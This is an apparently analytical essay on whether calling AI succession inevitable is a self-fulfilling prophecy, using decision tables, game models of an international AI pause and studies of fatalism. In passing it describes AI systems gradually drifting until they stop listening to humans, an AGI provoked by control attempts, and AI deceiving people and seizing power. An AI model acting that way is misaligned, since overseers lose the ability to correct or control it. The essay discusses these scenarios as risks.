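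| | Large bomb | Small bomb | No bomb | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the shelter | −101 | 99 | 99 | about 32 |
| Finish supper | −100 | −100 | 100 | about −33 |

Going to the shelter is much the better choice, even though staying at supper seems better whether you start by assuming that you will die or that you will live. Assuming that you will live leaves out the case in which staying at supper kills you.

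Bledin compares this to a puzzle about cats. Grandma Rose has two orange cats and a grey one, Grandma Pearl has two grey cats and an orange one, and one of the six has gone missing. If the cat is Rose's, it is more likely to be orange, and if it is Pearl's, it is more likely to be grey. So on either supposition, the two colours are not equally likely. But they are equally likely for someone who doesn't know whose cat it is, because there are three cats of each colour.

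With Bledin's values, the man loses 1 by walking and gains 200 if the bomb is small, so he should go as long as the chance of a small bomb is above 1 in 200. He should go even if the bomb is 99 per cent likely to be large. A likely disaster can be well worth guarding against when the precaution is easy and the stakes are high.

### When nobody is going to try

A fatalist could say of AI, as of the bombs, that if AI systems are going to take over, they will do so whether or not people resist. This is true in the undemanding sense, but we can't infer from it what resistance would achieve. The prudential argument works only if the sentence means that succession would happen even if people seriously resisted. A forecast of succession supports that claim only if the forecaster has considered what would happen if they did.

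Many forecasters have no reason to ask whether resistance would work. Someone who wants to know what will happen may look at the money going into AI, the rivalry between companies and the lack of a treaty, and conclude that succession is nearly certain. That forecast rests partly on the lack of resistance, so it can't show that resistance would change nothing. Using it that way is like predicting that a patient will die without treatment, then withholding treatment because of the prediction.

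The hardest case is an outcome that is 99 per cent likely because almost nobody will try to stop it. A forecast like this combines two possibilities, that people will mostly resist and that they mostly won't. Let r be the chance that they mostly resist. As before, q is the chance of succession if they do. Let p now be the chance if they don't, whether they welcome succession or just let it happen. The overall chance of succession is then:

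rq + (1 − r)p

If succession is certain when people don't resist, then p is 1 and the formula simplifies to 1 − r(1 − q). This equals 0.99 whenever r(1 − q) is 0.01, which is true in very different situations.

| Chance that people mostly resist (r) | Chance of succession if they do (q) | Overall chance of succession |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 99% |
| 2% | 50% | 99% |
| 10% | 90% | 99% |
| 100% | 99% | 99% |

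In the top row, resistance would be certain to work, and succession is likely only because people are very unlikely to resist. In the bottom row, people are sure to resist and almost sure to fail. Someone who hears only "99 per cent" can't tell these situations apart, although the advice should be quite different in each. The person who thought AI successors would be decent but not as good as a human future had a threshold for q of about 0.63, so they should support resistance in the top two rows and oppose it in the bottom two.

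We can tell roughly where in the table we are from the reason for the forecast. If succession is 99 per cent likely *because* almost nobody will try to stop it, then a serious attempt would have a real chance. If resistance were bound to fail anyway, the lack of it wouldn't be what made succession so likely. So in the hard case, the forecast implies that resistance would make a difference.

This is less comforting for a person deciding alone. Suppose a river is rising and two hundred people with sandbags could hold it back, but hardly anyone is going to come, so the town is 99 per cent likely to flood. A man with one sandbag won't save the town, and he is right to say so. But he would be wrong to tell a packed town meeting that nothing can be done, because the people there could hold the river back. He might achieve more by persuading others to come than by carrying a sandbag himself.

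In a town further downstream, the river will rise ten metres above any wall that people could build by morning. The flood is 99 per cent likely there too, but the residents should stop filling sandbags and leave.

Dummett distinguishes two ways of knowing about the future, which explains why the people at the meeting are in a special position. We can predict the future from causes, or we can know what we intend to do. If I can predict from causes that something won't happen, I can't consistently believe that I can bring it about. But if I know that it won't happen only because I intend to prevent it, I lose that knowledge as soon as I change my mind. A visitor might predict the flood from the townspeople's laziness, but the townspeople can't treat their staying at home as just another fact about the river, because it depends on what they decide. A government that calls succession inevitable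 because it doesn't intend to regulate AI is likewise describing its own policy, which it could change.

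## How a prediction can bring itself about

When a government calls AI succession inevitable because it has no plans to regulate, some other governments may conclude that no international pause will happen and stop preparing for one, which makes a pause less likely. The critics' complaint about defeatism depends on this kind of loop, in which a forecast helps cause what it forecasts. The effect is strong in some situations and almost absent in others, depending mostly on what people stand to gain by cooperating.

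### The run on the Last National Bank

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the sociologist Robert Merton coined the term and defined it as "a false definition of the situation evoking a new behavior" that makes the false idea come true.

Robert Merton's example is an invented bank, the Last National Bank, which is flourishing in 1932. A rumour starts that it can't repay its depositors, and two dozen factory workers queue to withdraw their money before it runs out. The queue alarms other depositors, who want their money too. No bank keeps enough cash to repay everybody at once, so within two days the bank fails. The rumour was false when it started, but the depositors made it true by believing it and withdrawing their money.

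Four things had to hold for this to happen:

1. The bank was not already going to fail.
2. Depositors believed the rumour.
3. Believing it changed what they did.
4. What they did made the bank fail.

If the managers had already gambled the money away, the rumour would have been correct. Depositors who didn't believe it would have left their savings in the bank, and so would believers who had no way to withdraw. And some outcomes don't depend on anything people do. Merton mentions Halley's comet, whose orbit stays the same whatever astronomers predict.

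It can be hard to tell whether an outcome would have happened without the prediction. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) gives the example of police who charge an unruly crowd, which then fights back. Biggs suggests asking whether a different belief would have led to a different result, rather than the odd question of whether the crowd was really peaceful all along. If the crowd would have gone home had the police held back, the police's belief was at least arbitrary, even if it wasn't false. Similarly, anyone who says forecasts of AI succession are self-fulfilling has to show that people who expected to stay in charge would act differently, and would then stay in charge.

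Biggs adds the condition that some of the people involved misunderstand what happened. The depositors think the bank failed because it was unsound, not because they withdrew their money. Merton notes that the prophet will make the same mistake and cite the collapse as proof that he was right from the beginning. British drivers, by contrast, keep left because they expect everyone else to, and they know this is why, so Biggs counts it as a convention and not a self-fulfilling prophecy. People who understand their situation this way can agree to change it, as Sweden did when it switched to driving on the right in 1967.

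Giving up is only one way of fulfilling a prophecy. Merton also describes two nations that believe war between them is "inevitable". Each arms in self-defence and sees the other's defences as a threat, and the preparations help to start the war. Totschnig's fear that attempts to control an AGI could provoke it has the same structure, so supporters of the prudential argument can appeal to self-fulfilling prophecies too. Believing that an outcome is inevitable can also motivate people to work for it. Biggs mentions Marxists, who could believe that revolution was inevitable and conclude that they should foment it. An engineer who is sure that AI succession is coming might likewise decide to help bring it about.

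Rumours seem to make sound banks fail less often than Merton's story suggests. Biggs reviews studies of American bank runs and finds clear evidence that runs made sound banks temporarily suspend withdrawals, but little evidence that runs often made such banks fail. In the 1930s, and even in the Chicago panic of 1932, where Merton set his story, the banks that failed had differed from the survivors beforehand. Large depositors knew more about the banks' finances and kept their confidence in the solvent ones.

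Something similar happened in an online experiment by Salganik and Watts, which Biggs also describes. They reversed the popularity rankings on a music site, so that users thought the least popular songs were the most popular. Downloads followed the false rankings, but the very best songs gradually climbed back up. A false belief can strongly influence people and still weaken if they keep getting evidence of their own. Depositors can look into a bank's finances and listeners can play a song, but people can't get that kind of evidence about a pause in AI development if nobody attempts one.

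### Forecasts that stay true after people hear them

Some predictions prevent what they predict. Merton called these suicidal prophecies, and the usual term now is self-defeating. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of a traffic service that predicts a quiet road, which drivers then fill. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) describes an election forecast so confident that the favourite's supporters don't bother to vote. In the paper's formula for this effect, a candidate's 90 per cent chance of winning drops to about 64 per cent if a forecaster publishes it. A forecast of complete certainty lowers the favourite's chance to 50 per cent.

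People who issue warnings, as Hendrycks does about selfish AIs, usually hope to prevent what they predict. A forecast of AI succession could therefore make succession more or less likely, depending on whether listeners take it as a warning or as proof that succession is inevitable.

The philosopher Karl Popper (1957), in the lecture *Science*, uses "Oedipus effect" for any influence of a prediction on the event it predicts, so the term covers both effects. In the myth, an oracle says that Oedipus will kill his father. His parents abandon him as a baby to prevent it, so he grows up without knowing them and later kills a stranger who turns out to be his father. Popper points out that the oracle's prediction began the chain of causes.

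In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasting was impossible, because people would react to any authoritative forecast and so make it wrong. In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), Grunberg and Modigliani wrote about prices and distinguished private predictions, which nobody can react to, from public ones. Herbert Simon wrote about elections in a paper published the same year. But all three argued that a forecaster can sometimes allow for the reaction in advance and publish a number that is still right after everyone has reacted to it.

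Suppose a candidate would get 62 per cent of the vote if nobody published a forecast. Her supporters relax when she seems to be winning, so she loses half a point for every point above 50 that a published forecast gives her. If the published forecast is 62, she loses 6 points and gets 56, so the forecast is wrong. If it is 58, she loses 4 points and gets 58, so the forecast is right, although an unpublished forecast would have had to be 62.

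A graph shows why such a number exists. The horizontal axis represents the published forecast and the vertical axis represents the result, both from 0 to 100. One line shows the result each possible forecast would lead to. In the election example, this line slopes gently downwards. A diagonal line from the bottom left corner to the top right marks all the points where the forecast equals the result.

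The line of results has to run from the left edge of the square to the right edge. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that if you draw it without lifting your pencil or leaving the square, it must touch the diagonal. Where the two lines meet, the forecast comes true after people have heard it. Mathematicians call this a fixed point, because putting the forecast in gives the same number back.

The argument assumes that a tiny change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in the result. Some authors think this assumption is false of social life and that the 1954 result therefore rarely applies. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) traces this view to Henshel. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in otherwise well-behaved model economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow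 class of data. Even if a correct forecast exists, people may be unable to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, notes that the forecaster in Grunberg and Modigliani's model has to know exactly how people will react, including how much they will believe her.

Forecasters who make many predictions can avoid some of these difficulties. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) describes a forecaster who corrects for past errors after each round, then chooses at random among the rules she used along the way. Her forecasts will match the results on average, however abruptly people react. But Perdomo also shows that such forecasts can still explain none of the variation between cases. A method that learns from many rounds is also not much help with AI succession, which might happen only once.

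The line must cross the diagonal at least once, but it may do so several times. Each crossing is a forecast that would come true if people heard and believed it, so when there are several, the one they believe helps determine the outcome.

### Ten states consider a pause

In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, ten states are considering a pause on building the most powerful AI systems, and the pause will hold if at least seven join. A state that joins gains 10 if the pause holds, because the world is safer, and loses 4 if the pause fails, because it has fallen behind its rivals for nothing. A state that stays out gets 0 either way.

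Let p be the chance that the pause holds. Suppose each state takes this chance as given, much as a depositor assumes that her own savings won't sink the bank. Joining is then worth:

10p − 4(1 − p) = 14p − 4

This is above 0 when p is more than 4/14, or about 29 per cent.

Now a respected institute announces that the pause has a 5 per cent chance of holding, and all ten states believe it. Joining seems to be worth −3.3, so nobody joins and the pause fails, as they expected. If the institute had said 90 per cent, joining would have seemed to be worth 8.6, all ten states would have joined, and the pause would have held. Only the forecast differs between the two cases, since the states have the same interests and face the same danger from AI in both.

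Suppose a frightening accident causes a pause 5 per cent of the time even when nobody plans to join, and some crisis wrecks the pause 10 per cent of the time even when everyone joins. On the graph, the line of results stays at 5 until the forecast reaches 29, then jumps to 90 and stays there. It meets the diagonal at 5 and 90, so a forecast of either 5 or 90 per cent would be exactly right.

This is an assurance problem, like the one Totschnig sees between humanity and an AGI, but with ten parties. Palacio-Vera calls people in this position, such as bank depositors, "trackers" because they do whatever they expect others to do. He contrasts them with "hermits", such as drivers choosing between two roads, who do the opposite of what they expect others to do. Forecasts can be self-fulfilling where nearly everyone is a tracker and self-defeating where nearly everyone is a hermit.

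The institute can't defend its 5 per cent forecast by pointing out that the pause failed, because a forecast of 90 per cent would have been just as accurate. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare situations like this to echo chambers, since nothing people observe afterwards contradicts the prediction. Biggs's word "arbitrary" describes the 5 per cent forecast better than "false" does, because when the institute made it, what the states would do still depended on what they came to expect.

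In this model, pessimism does damage only when it stops states from joining. Lowering the institute's forecast from 90 to 60 per cent changes nothing, because every state still joins, but lowering it from 35 to 25 per cent makes the pause fail. The effect also depends on how much the states trust the institute. If they start out thinking the chance is 10 per cent and move halfway towards any forecast they hear, they will join after a forecast of 90 per cent, which brings them to 50, but not after a forecast of 40 per cent, which brings them only to 25.

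The tipping point is at 29 per cent because a state loses fairly little by joining a pause that fails, compared with what it gains from one that succeeds. If the state lost 30 instead of 4, perhaps because it would never catch up with its rivals, the tipping point would be 30/40, or 75 per cent, and even a mildly gloomy forecast would stop the pause. Biggs explains bank runs in a similar way. You lose very little by withdrawing your savings from a sound bank, but you may lose everything by leaving them in a bad one, so it makes sense to act on a weak rumour.

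A pessimistic forecast may also be right for reasons unrelated to belief. Suppose four of the ten governments are determined to build powerful AI whatever the others do. Then at most six will join, and the pause will fail even if the institute announces 90 per cent and everyone believes it. Telling people that such a pause will fail is not defeatism, because it could not have succeeded.

If the states are holding back because they doubt that enough others will sign, they can solve the problem without a more optimistic forecast from the institute. They could sign a treaty that binds nobody until seven have ratified it. A state that signs then loses nothing if too few others do, so signing is worthwhile at any chance of success above zero, and a forecast of 5 per cent is no longer a reason to refuse.

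Deposit insurance works on the same principle, by removing depositors' reason to run. According to Merton, American bank suspensions averaged 2,276 a year around the time of the 1929 crash, and only 28 a year in the twelve years after the federal government introduced deposit insurance and other banking laws. Insurance was probably not the only cause of the drop. Biggs reports an estimate that earlier insurance schemes in some US states halved the number of suspensions due to runs, but runs had caused only a small proportion of suspensions.

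### When it pays to stay outside

The example becomes a free-rider problem if one payoff changes, so that a state outside the pause gets 12 instead of 0 when the pause holds. That state is as safe as everyone else and can also keep developing and selling AI that the others have given up. Each party would therefore like the joint effort to succeed but would rather leave the work to others.

| Other states that join | Value of joining | Value of staying out, original version | Value of staying out, free-rider version |
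|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| Exactly 6 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 or more | 10 | 0 | 12 |

A state has a reason to join the pause only if exactly six others join, because the pause needs seven members to hold. If fewer others join, the pause fails whatever the state does, and if more join, it holds anyway, so in both cases the state does better outside.

A state that takes the chance of success as given now compares 14p − 4 with 12p. Joining is better only if p is above 2, which is impossible for a probability. Even a state that is sure the pause will hold prefers to stay out and collect 12. So if the institute announces 90 per cent and everyone believes it, nobody joins and the forecast is wrong. With the same accidents as before, the line of results on the graph is now flat at 5 and meets the diagonal only once, so the only correct forecast is 5 per cent. That forecast would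 be correct whether or not anyone believed it.

Confidence can work here only if exactly seven states join. If any of the seven leaves, the pause collapses and that state's gain falls from 10 to 0, so it stays. The three outsiders each gain 12, so they have no reason to join. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no party would do better by changing its choice alone. *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium* (Kakade and Foster, 2008) shows that when players repeatedly choose their best response to a well-designed public forecast, the forecasts are often close to such an equilibrium. In the free-rider version, the institute could therefore predict that seven named states will join and the other three won't, and the prediction would come true if all ten believed it.

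But this arrangement is fragile. All ten states would rather be among the three outsiders, so they will argue about which seven are named. It also needs all seven to join. If each named state thinks the other six are each 80 per cent likely to join, independently of one another, it will put the chance that all six join at only about 26 per cent. That is below the 29 per cent needed, so it will stay out. In the original version, where at least six of nine others have to join, the same 80 per cent gives a chance of about 91 per cent.

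More than seven states will join a pause only if somebody makes staying out less attractive. Suppose the members of a successful pause penalize outsiders, perhaps by refusing to sell them advanced chips. If the penalty is f, staying out is worth (12 − f)p, and a state that takes the chance of success as given will join when p is above 4 ÷ (2 + f).

| Penalty on outsiders when the pause holds | A state joins if it thinks the chance of success is above |
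|---|---|
| 0 | No chance is high enough |
| 3 | 80% |
| 6 | 50% |
| 12 | 29% |

A penalty of 2 or less achieves nothing, however confident everyone is. Above that, the free-rider problem becomes an assurance problem, and forecasts can affect the outcome again. With a penalty of 3, states need a great deal of confidence, so even a forecast of 70 per cent would make the pause fail. A penalty of 12 removes the whole advantage of staying outside, and the tipping point returns to 29 per cent. The treaty that binds nobody until seven have ratified cannot replace a penalty, because it protects members from a failed pause but still leaves outsiders with a payoff of 12 when the pause succeeds.

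The charge of defeatism is therefore strongest in an assurance problem, where persuading governments that a pause will fail may remove the confidence that was all it still needed. The charge is weaker in a free-rider problem, where governments would break away even from a pause they expected to succeed, so inspections and penalties matter more to a pause than forecasts do. Pessimism could still do harm there at an earlier stage, because it takes several states to set up inspections and penalties, and each may be willing to help pay for them only if it expects the others to do the same. Which problem the real AI race resembles depends on what governments and companies gain by staying out of a pause.

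## Evidence that belief in inevitability weakens resistance

In Merton's story, the rumour ruined the bank because believing it changed what depositors did. The critics' case against calling AI succession inevitable also depends on belief in a forecast changing how people act. Psychologists and economists have looked for this effect in studies of elections, tuition fees, smoking bans, climate change and a virus. Their results apply to AI only by analogy, and the effects are mostly small.

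### Liking what seems likely

*Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (Kay, Jimenez and Jost, 2002) describes a short survey of 288 people at San Francisco airport, a shopping mall and Stanford University in the week before the American presidential election of November 2000. The survey opened with a forecast from experts who had supposedly predicted the last four elections to within one percentage point. The forecast had five versions, ranging from a 51–43 win for Al Gore to a 51–43 win for George W. Bush. People then rated, from 1 to 9, how desirable a win by each man would be for them.

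Republicans and Democrats both tended to rate a candidate's victory as more desirable when the forecast made it look more likely. They rated a win by their own candidate as less desirable when he seemed likely to lose (sour grapes), and a win by his opponent as more desirable when the opponent seemed likely to win (sweet lemons). People with no party showed no such tendency. One of the four party results, the Democrats' higher ratings of a Bush victory when it seemed likely, is uncertain because it was only marginally significant and its reported F and p values don't match.

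Converting the other test statistics into shares of variance shows that the forecast accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in ratings of Bush that the other factors leave unexplained, and about 6 per cent for Gore. The corresponding figures for party are about 42 per cent for Bush and 39 per cent for Gore. So the forecasts shifted people's feelings slightly, but Republicans and Democrats still wanted their own party's candidate.

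An election forecast also shows what other voters want, so people may have been copying them. To rule this out, Kay and colleagues ran a second study with 203 Stanford students, who read that the university's trustees put the chance of a change in tuition fees at 20, 50 or 80 per cent. The change was an increase or a decrease, and either very large or small. The more likely a very large change seemed, the more desirable students rated it, even when it was an increase. The likelihood of a small change had no such effect. This difference between large and small changes accounts for about 6 per cent of the variance, calculated in the same way.

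In both studies, people adjusted their feelings most when they had a lot at stake. If this carries over to AI, a forecast of succession should soften the views of people who care about the outcome more than the views of those who have barely thought about it. But the students still preferred lower fees to higher ones, however likely the increase. The study also measured feelings rather than actions, and a student who finds a fee increase slightly less bad than before can still protest against it.

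Successionists often call succession both inevitable and good, and these experiments help explain why. Surveys had long found that people rate likely events as desirable. A 1975 study by Eiser and Eiser, cited by Kay and colleagues, found an average correlation of 0.54 between the two ratings across 39 possible future events. That could mean that expecting an event makes people like it more, or that people think an event is likelier because they want it. Kay and colleagues showed that the first effect occurs by changing the forecast and finding that the desirability ratings changed too. Their experiments don't rule out the second effect, and an engineer who has always wanted thinking machines may find it easy to believe that they are coming.

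Kristin Laurin, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, studied what happens when an expected change arrives. Her *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018) reports three field studies. In one, according to Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*, she surveyed 29 San Franciscans the day before a ban on selling plastic water bottles took effect, and 50 in the following week. The later group viewed the ban more favourably. The evidence is weak because the samples were tiny and the two groups consisted of different people.

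The second study was better designed. Laurin asked 248 smokers in Ontario how much of their smoking they did in places where a new law was about to forbid it, and later asked them again. The 127 who answered the second survey just before the law took effect gave much the same answers as the first time. The 121 who answered just after it took effect said they had smoked less in those places than they had originally reported. They seem to have adjusted their memories so that the law would bother them less.

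In the third study, 621 Americans gave their opinion of Donald Trump in December 2016, just before his inauguration in January, and in the three days after it. After the inauguration, their opinions were nearly twice as likely to have improved as to have worsened. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*, the shift appeared even among those who had wanted another candidate and those who thought he had performed badly at the inauguration. The shift was associated with a feeling that his presidency had become real.

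In the Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?*, Laurin says that a situation feels real when people are completely certain of its consequences and can't physically escape them. They may then feel less able to change the situation and more inclined to change how they feel about it. Calling AI succession inevitable presents it as certain and inescapable in this way.

But the timing of her results makes them hard to apply to forecasts. People adjusted more in the days after Ontario's smoking ban began and the new American president took office than in the days before, when both changes were already almost certain. A forecast that AI will succeed us at some unknown date is much less definite than either. Her findings may be more relevant to a gradual takeover, in which AI systems took control of one ministry or industry at a time. People might object to each step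 beforehand and mind it less afterwards, and would then be easier to persuade to accept the next. Laurin says that polls about a planned policy will overestimate the opposition to it once it takes effect.

### From fatalism to doing less

*Unstoppable climate change?* (Mayer and Smith, 2019) used two international surveys covering more than 50,000 people in 48 countries. People who saw climate change as dangerous were more likely to have changed their behaviour and to say they would pay to address it. People who believed it was unstoppable were less likely to do either, and the link between perceived danger and action also varied with this belief. Someone can therefore worry about the climate and still do little because they think nothing will help.

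Surveys like these can't show whether the fatalism or the inaction came first. Someone who doesn't want to give up his car may find it convenient to believe that the climate is past saving. Something similar may have happened with COVID-19. Work by Lifshin and colleagues suggests that people can become motivated to feel helpless because helplessness excuses inaction and reduces anxiety. If so, some of the fatalism in the surveys results from inaction, and arguing people out of it might not make them act.

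People can also be fatalistic about whether others will act. For *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action*, Peter Andre and colleagues (2024) surveyed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. Sixty-nine per cent said they would give 1 per cent of their household income every month to fight global warming, but people guessed, on average, that only 43 per cent of others in their country would. People were also more willing to contribute if they thought others were.

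In an assurance problem, underestimating others' willingness to contribute could make an otherwise viable scheme fail, and governments might underestimate one another's interest in an AI pause in the same way. But Andre and colleagues asked about climate change, and their respondents could say yes without paying anything. The share who would actually pay may be closer to the 43 per cent that people guessed than to the 69 per cent who said they would.

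Experiments during the pandemic give firmer evidence of cause and effect. In *Fatalism, Beliefs, and Behaviors During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2022), Akesson, Ashworth-Hayes and colleagues randomly showed some people a high or low expert estimate of how infectious the virus was. Most people had thought it far more infectious than experts did, and the information partly corrected them. The more infectious people thought the virus was, the less willing they were to take precautions. Akesson and colleagues call this the fatalism effect.

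That can be rational, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose you will meet twenty infectious people, and a mask halves your chance of catching the virus each time. If each meeting carries a 1 per cent risk, the mask cuts your overall risk from about 18 per cent to about 10. If each carries a 30 per cent risk, the mask only cuts it from nearly 100 per cent to 96. The mask helps less when the virus is more infectious, so people who overestimate the risk can reasonably decide not to wear one. In the same way, someone who overestimates how hard AI is to stop could reason well and still give up too soon.

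The experiment in *Fatalism in the Early Days of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Hayes and Clerk, 2021) is closer still to the prudential argument because of what participants read. On 27 March 2020, eleven days into a fifteen-day effort by Americans to slow the virus, Hayes and Clerk randomly assigned people to three groups. One group read an opinion piece arguing that the virus was unstoppable and that it would be better to let it run its course and get back to normal. Another read that social distancing was working in China and South Korea and would buy time for a vaccine. The third read nothing. Hayes and Clerk excluded people who failed attention and comprehension checks, which left 851 participants.

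The table gives the effect of each message compared with no message. Effects are in Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. By convention, an effect below 0.2 is very small.

| Message | Effect on fatalism | Effect on support for distancing and lockdowns |
|---|---|---|
| The virus is unstoppable | +0.17 | 0.00 |
| Distancing works | −0.22 | +0.21 |

The fatalistic message made people slightly more fatalistic, by about a fifth of a point on a seven-point scale, but had no overall effect on their support for measures against the virus. Hayes and Clerk think that two effects cancelled out, with some readers becoming more fatalistic and therefore less supportive, and others resenting the message and becoming more supportive. The data fit this explanation only loosely. The 95 per cent interval for the first effect runs from −0.266 to 0.003, which just includes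 zero, and none of the personality traits they measured predicted which way a reader would react.

Fatalism and support had a strong negative correlation (−0.78) across the whole sample. The strength of that correlation is probably inflated, because the two questionnaires overlapped. The fatalism scale included a question about whether social distancing was a good way to fight the virus, and the support scale included one about whether people intended to practise it. Anyone who thought distancing was useless would score high on the first and low on the second, even if they were not otherwise fatalistic.

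Evidence that resistance was working somewhere strengthened people's intentions to resist, while the gloomy message didn't weaken them. This is an odd result for critics of the prudential argument, who mostly warn that talk of inevitability will weaken people's will to resist. However, a single article is a weak test. Someone at an AI company may hear from people they admire, every week for years, that nobody can stop the technology.

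### Race talk

Telling governments that they are in an AI race is a version of the inevitability premise. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then both at Cambridge, examined this framing in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), when a race to build superintelligence was still mostly rhetoric. They distinguished the dangers of an actual race, such as developers cutting corners on safety, from the dangers of describing AI development as a race. The description alone could make rivals more suspicious and cooperation harder, even if nobody was racing yet.

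In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that claims of an all-out race between the United States and China for superintelligence go beyond the evidence about China's aims, and that acting on these claims could start such a race. Merton described the same pattern in his example of two nations arming against each other.

Race talk weakens restraint because a politician who believes it can accept that slowing down would be safer and still vote against it, expecting a rival to take the lead. Neither work measures how many votes this argument has changed. That would be difficult, because a government might have refused to regulate anyway, to please its technology companies, and used China as the excuse. The case against race talk therefore rests on a plausible mechanism and on the history of arms races.

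Some people who argue that AI development is inevitable also have great influence over whether it continues. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, judges that stopping AI development, or even slowing it substantially, is not feasible. He argues that if one company held back, others would do the work nearly as fast, and that if every democracy held back, authoritarian states would carry on. He would rather deny those states advanced chips to give democracies some time to be careful.

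Amodei may be right, and he gives reasons that can be checked. But governments are likely to listen to the head of a leading AI company, so in an assurance problem his verdict could help make a pause fail, much as the institute's forecast did in the earlier example.

His essay also suggests that belief in inevitability does not weaken every kind of resistance. He has given up on a general halt but not on influencing the result, and his company employs many people on alignment work. For people like him, the belief shifts effort from restraint to alignment. Whether that is a loss depends on how well alignment work succeeds without the extra time restraint would have provided.

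### The resigned employee

The evidence from inside AI companies is mostly anecdotal. In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) describes a conversation with a man who builds AI at one of the big laboratories. He expected a superintelligence, which he hoped would be kind, to rule over humanity permanently. "It's not my preferred outcome," he told her, but he thought people could no longer stop superintelligence and saw no alternative. His greatest fear was that everyone would die. Teslo was struck by how casually he said this.

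The man isn't a successionist, since he would prefer a different future. But he no longer treats that future as an option, and he keeps helping to build the one he expects. Musk gave a similar reason for joining the race, though he at least hoped to steer it. Teslo says that after three weeks in San Francisco, she had already learned that this sort of thinking was not unusual there.

One remark by an unnamed man can't show that fatalism changed what anybody did. He might have taken the job for the salary or because the work interested him, and become resigned later. He might also press hard for safety in meetings that Teslo never saw. The company would presumably replace him if he left, but a building full of people who reason this way could make a difference together, as the townspeople could with their sandbags.

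Jan Kulveit suggests why such people might go further and start to welcome succession. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, published in October 2025, he treats ideas as things that spread from person to person, so that the ones people find most useful or comforting become common. Many people who work on AI like to think of themselves as good, but they also hear that their work could end in disaster. The conflict is uncomfortable, so they want a story that lets them keep both the job and their self-respect. That story has to make the builders heroes, put them on the right side of history and promise that the future will be good, as successionism does.

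The experiments fit his hypothesis in a general way. Kay and colleagues found that the people who warmed to outcomes they had not wanted were those with something at stake, and few people have more at stake in AI than those who have made it their career. Giving up can also bring relief, and Hayes and Clerk found that, after controlling for other emotions, more fatalistic people were a little less afraid of the virus, though also more depressed. But these effects were small, and a shift of a fraction of a point on a rating scale is far smaller than the change needed to welcome humanity's replacement.

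Readers of Kulveit's essay objected that he had explained a belief without testing it. Anyone can explain an opponent's belief this way. The economist Tyler Cowen, for example, has suggested that people enjoy believing in catastrophic AI risk because it makes them feel they hold a momentous secret. If Kulveit's explanation counts against successionism, Cowen's should count against Kulveit. One reader complained that people are mostly interested in how ideas spread because they want a scientific-sounding reason why their opponents are wrong, and that they seldom make predictions that could fail.

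Kulveit replied that he doesn't think most ideas spread by relieving discomfort. Many spread because they are useful, such as the rule that drivers stop at a red light. In his view, successionism doesn't help anyone predict or build anything, and the philosophy behind it is so hard that a clever person can produce deep-sounding reasons for almost any conclusion. He added that hardly any philosophers endorse it. Derek Shiller is one exception, and it would be a mistake to assume that Shiller is only comforting himself.

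*Why They Disagree* takes the opposite approach to Kulveit's, examining what guests on a popular podcast said about AI without making claims about their motives. It compares 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and finds that 7,526 contradict each other, mostly about what will happen and what would cause it. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both regard human extinction as unacceptable but disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. A person might hold either view because it is comforting, but only evidence about AI can show whether it is true.

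### Did the company come first?

The best-documented dispute about motives concerns Matthew Barnett, who founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, with Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil. Kulveit quotes the three founders' 2025 essay on hastening the technological revolution. A critic called the essay a good example of clever people rationalizing the harmful things they do. Another reader replied that the three had held similar views well before they started the company, so it could hardly have caused those views.

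The critic then cited a 2023 comment in which Barnett described AI systems doing nearly all the work in the economy, humans handing them the real power, and the systems' values slowly drifting until the systems stopped listening to humans. Barnett thought this was somewhat likely and "very bad", and wasn't sure what to do about it. He also saw some hope, because people could use AI to foresee the problem and ask it how to limit the harm. Barnett seemed to the critic to have gone from dreading this future to calling it inevitable and good, and to have forgotten his own argument that people might prevent it.

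Barnett replied that his views had changed, but less than the comment suggested. He said he had chosen his words badly in 2023 by not distinguishing AI systems that seize power by force from those that gain it gradually through legal rights and trade. He had always objected mainly to the first and still did. He thinks the second would probably be good, and he wants faster progress because he expects it to save billions of lives.

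The available evidence does not settle this argument. If Barnett's views came before the company, they may be the reason he started it. That would weaken Kulveit's hypothesis in this case, since people who already like the idea of succession would naturally go to work on it, and discomfort would not be needed to explain their approval. But his views could still have hardened once he had investors and employees, and the 2023 comment does read as gloomier than the essay. Another reader pointed out that nearly all of the essay is about why the technology is inevitable and only the final paragraph is about why it is good, which is an odd balance for people who are mainly excited about the benefits.

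A real test would need more than one man. Researchers could ask several hundred engineers what they think of succession before they join an AI company and again a year or two later, and ask the same of similar engineers who took jobs elsewhere. If Kulveit is right, the first group should become more favorable to succession than the second, and those who had worried most about AI should change the most. If the groups differ at the start and the gap stays the same, the engineers' views probably influenced which jobs they took.

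### Stories that AI systems learn from

Kulveit also suspects that chatbots help spread milder forms of successionism, such as talk of partnership with humans or cosmic evolution, because users protect and repeat the ones that win their sympathy. Separately, chatbots learn to write from human text, some of which predicts that AI systems will deceive people and seize power. Such predictions could help fulfil themselves by giving AI systems an example to follow, even if they don't discourage anyone.

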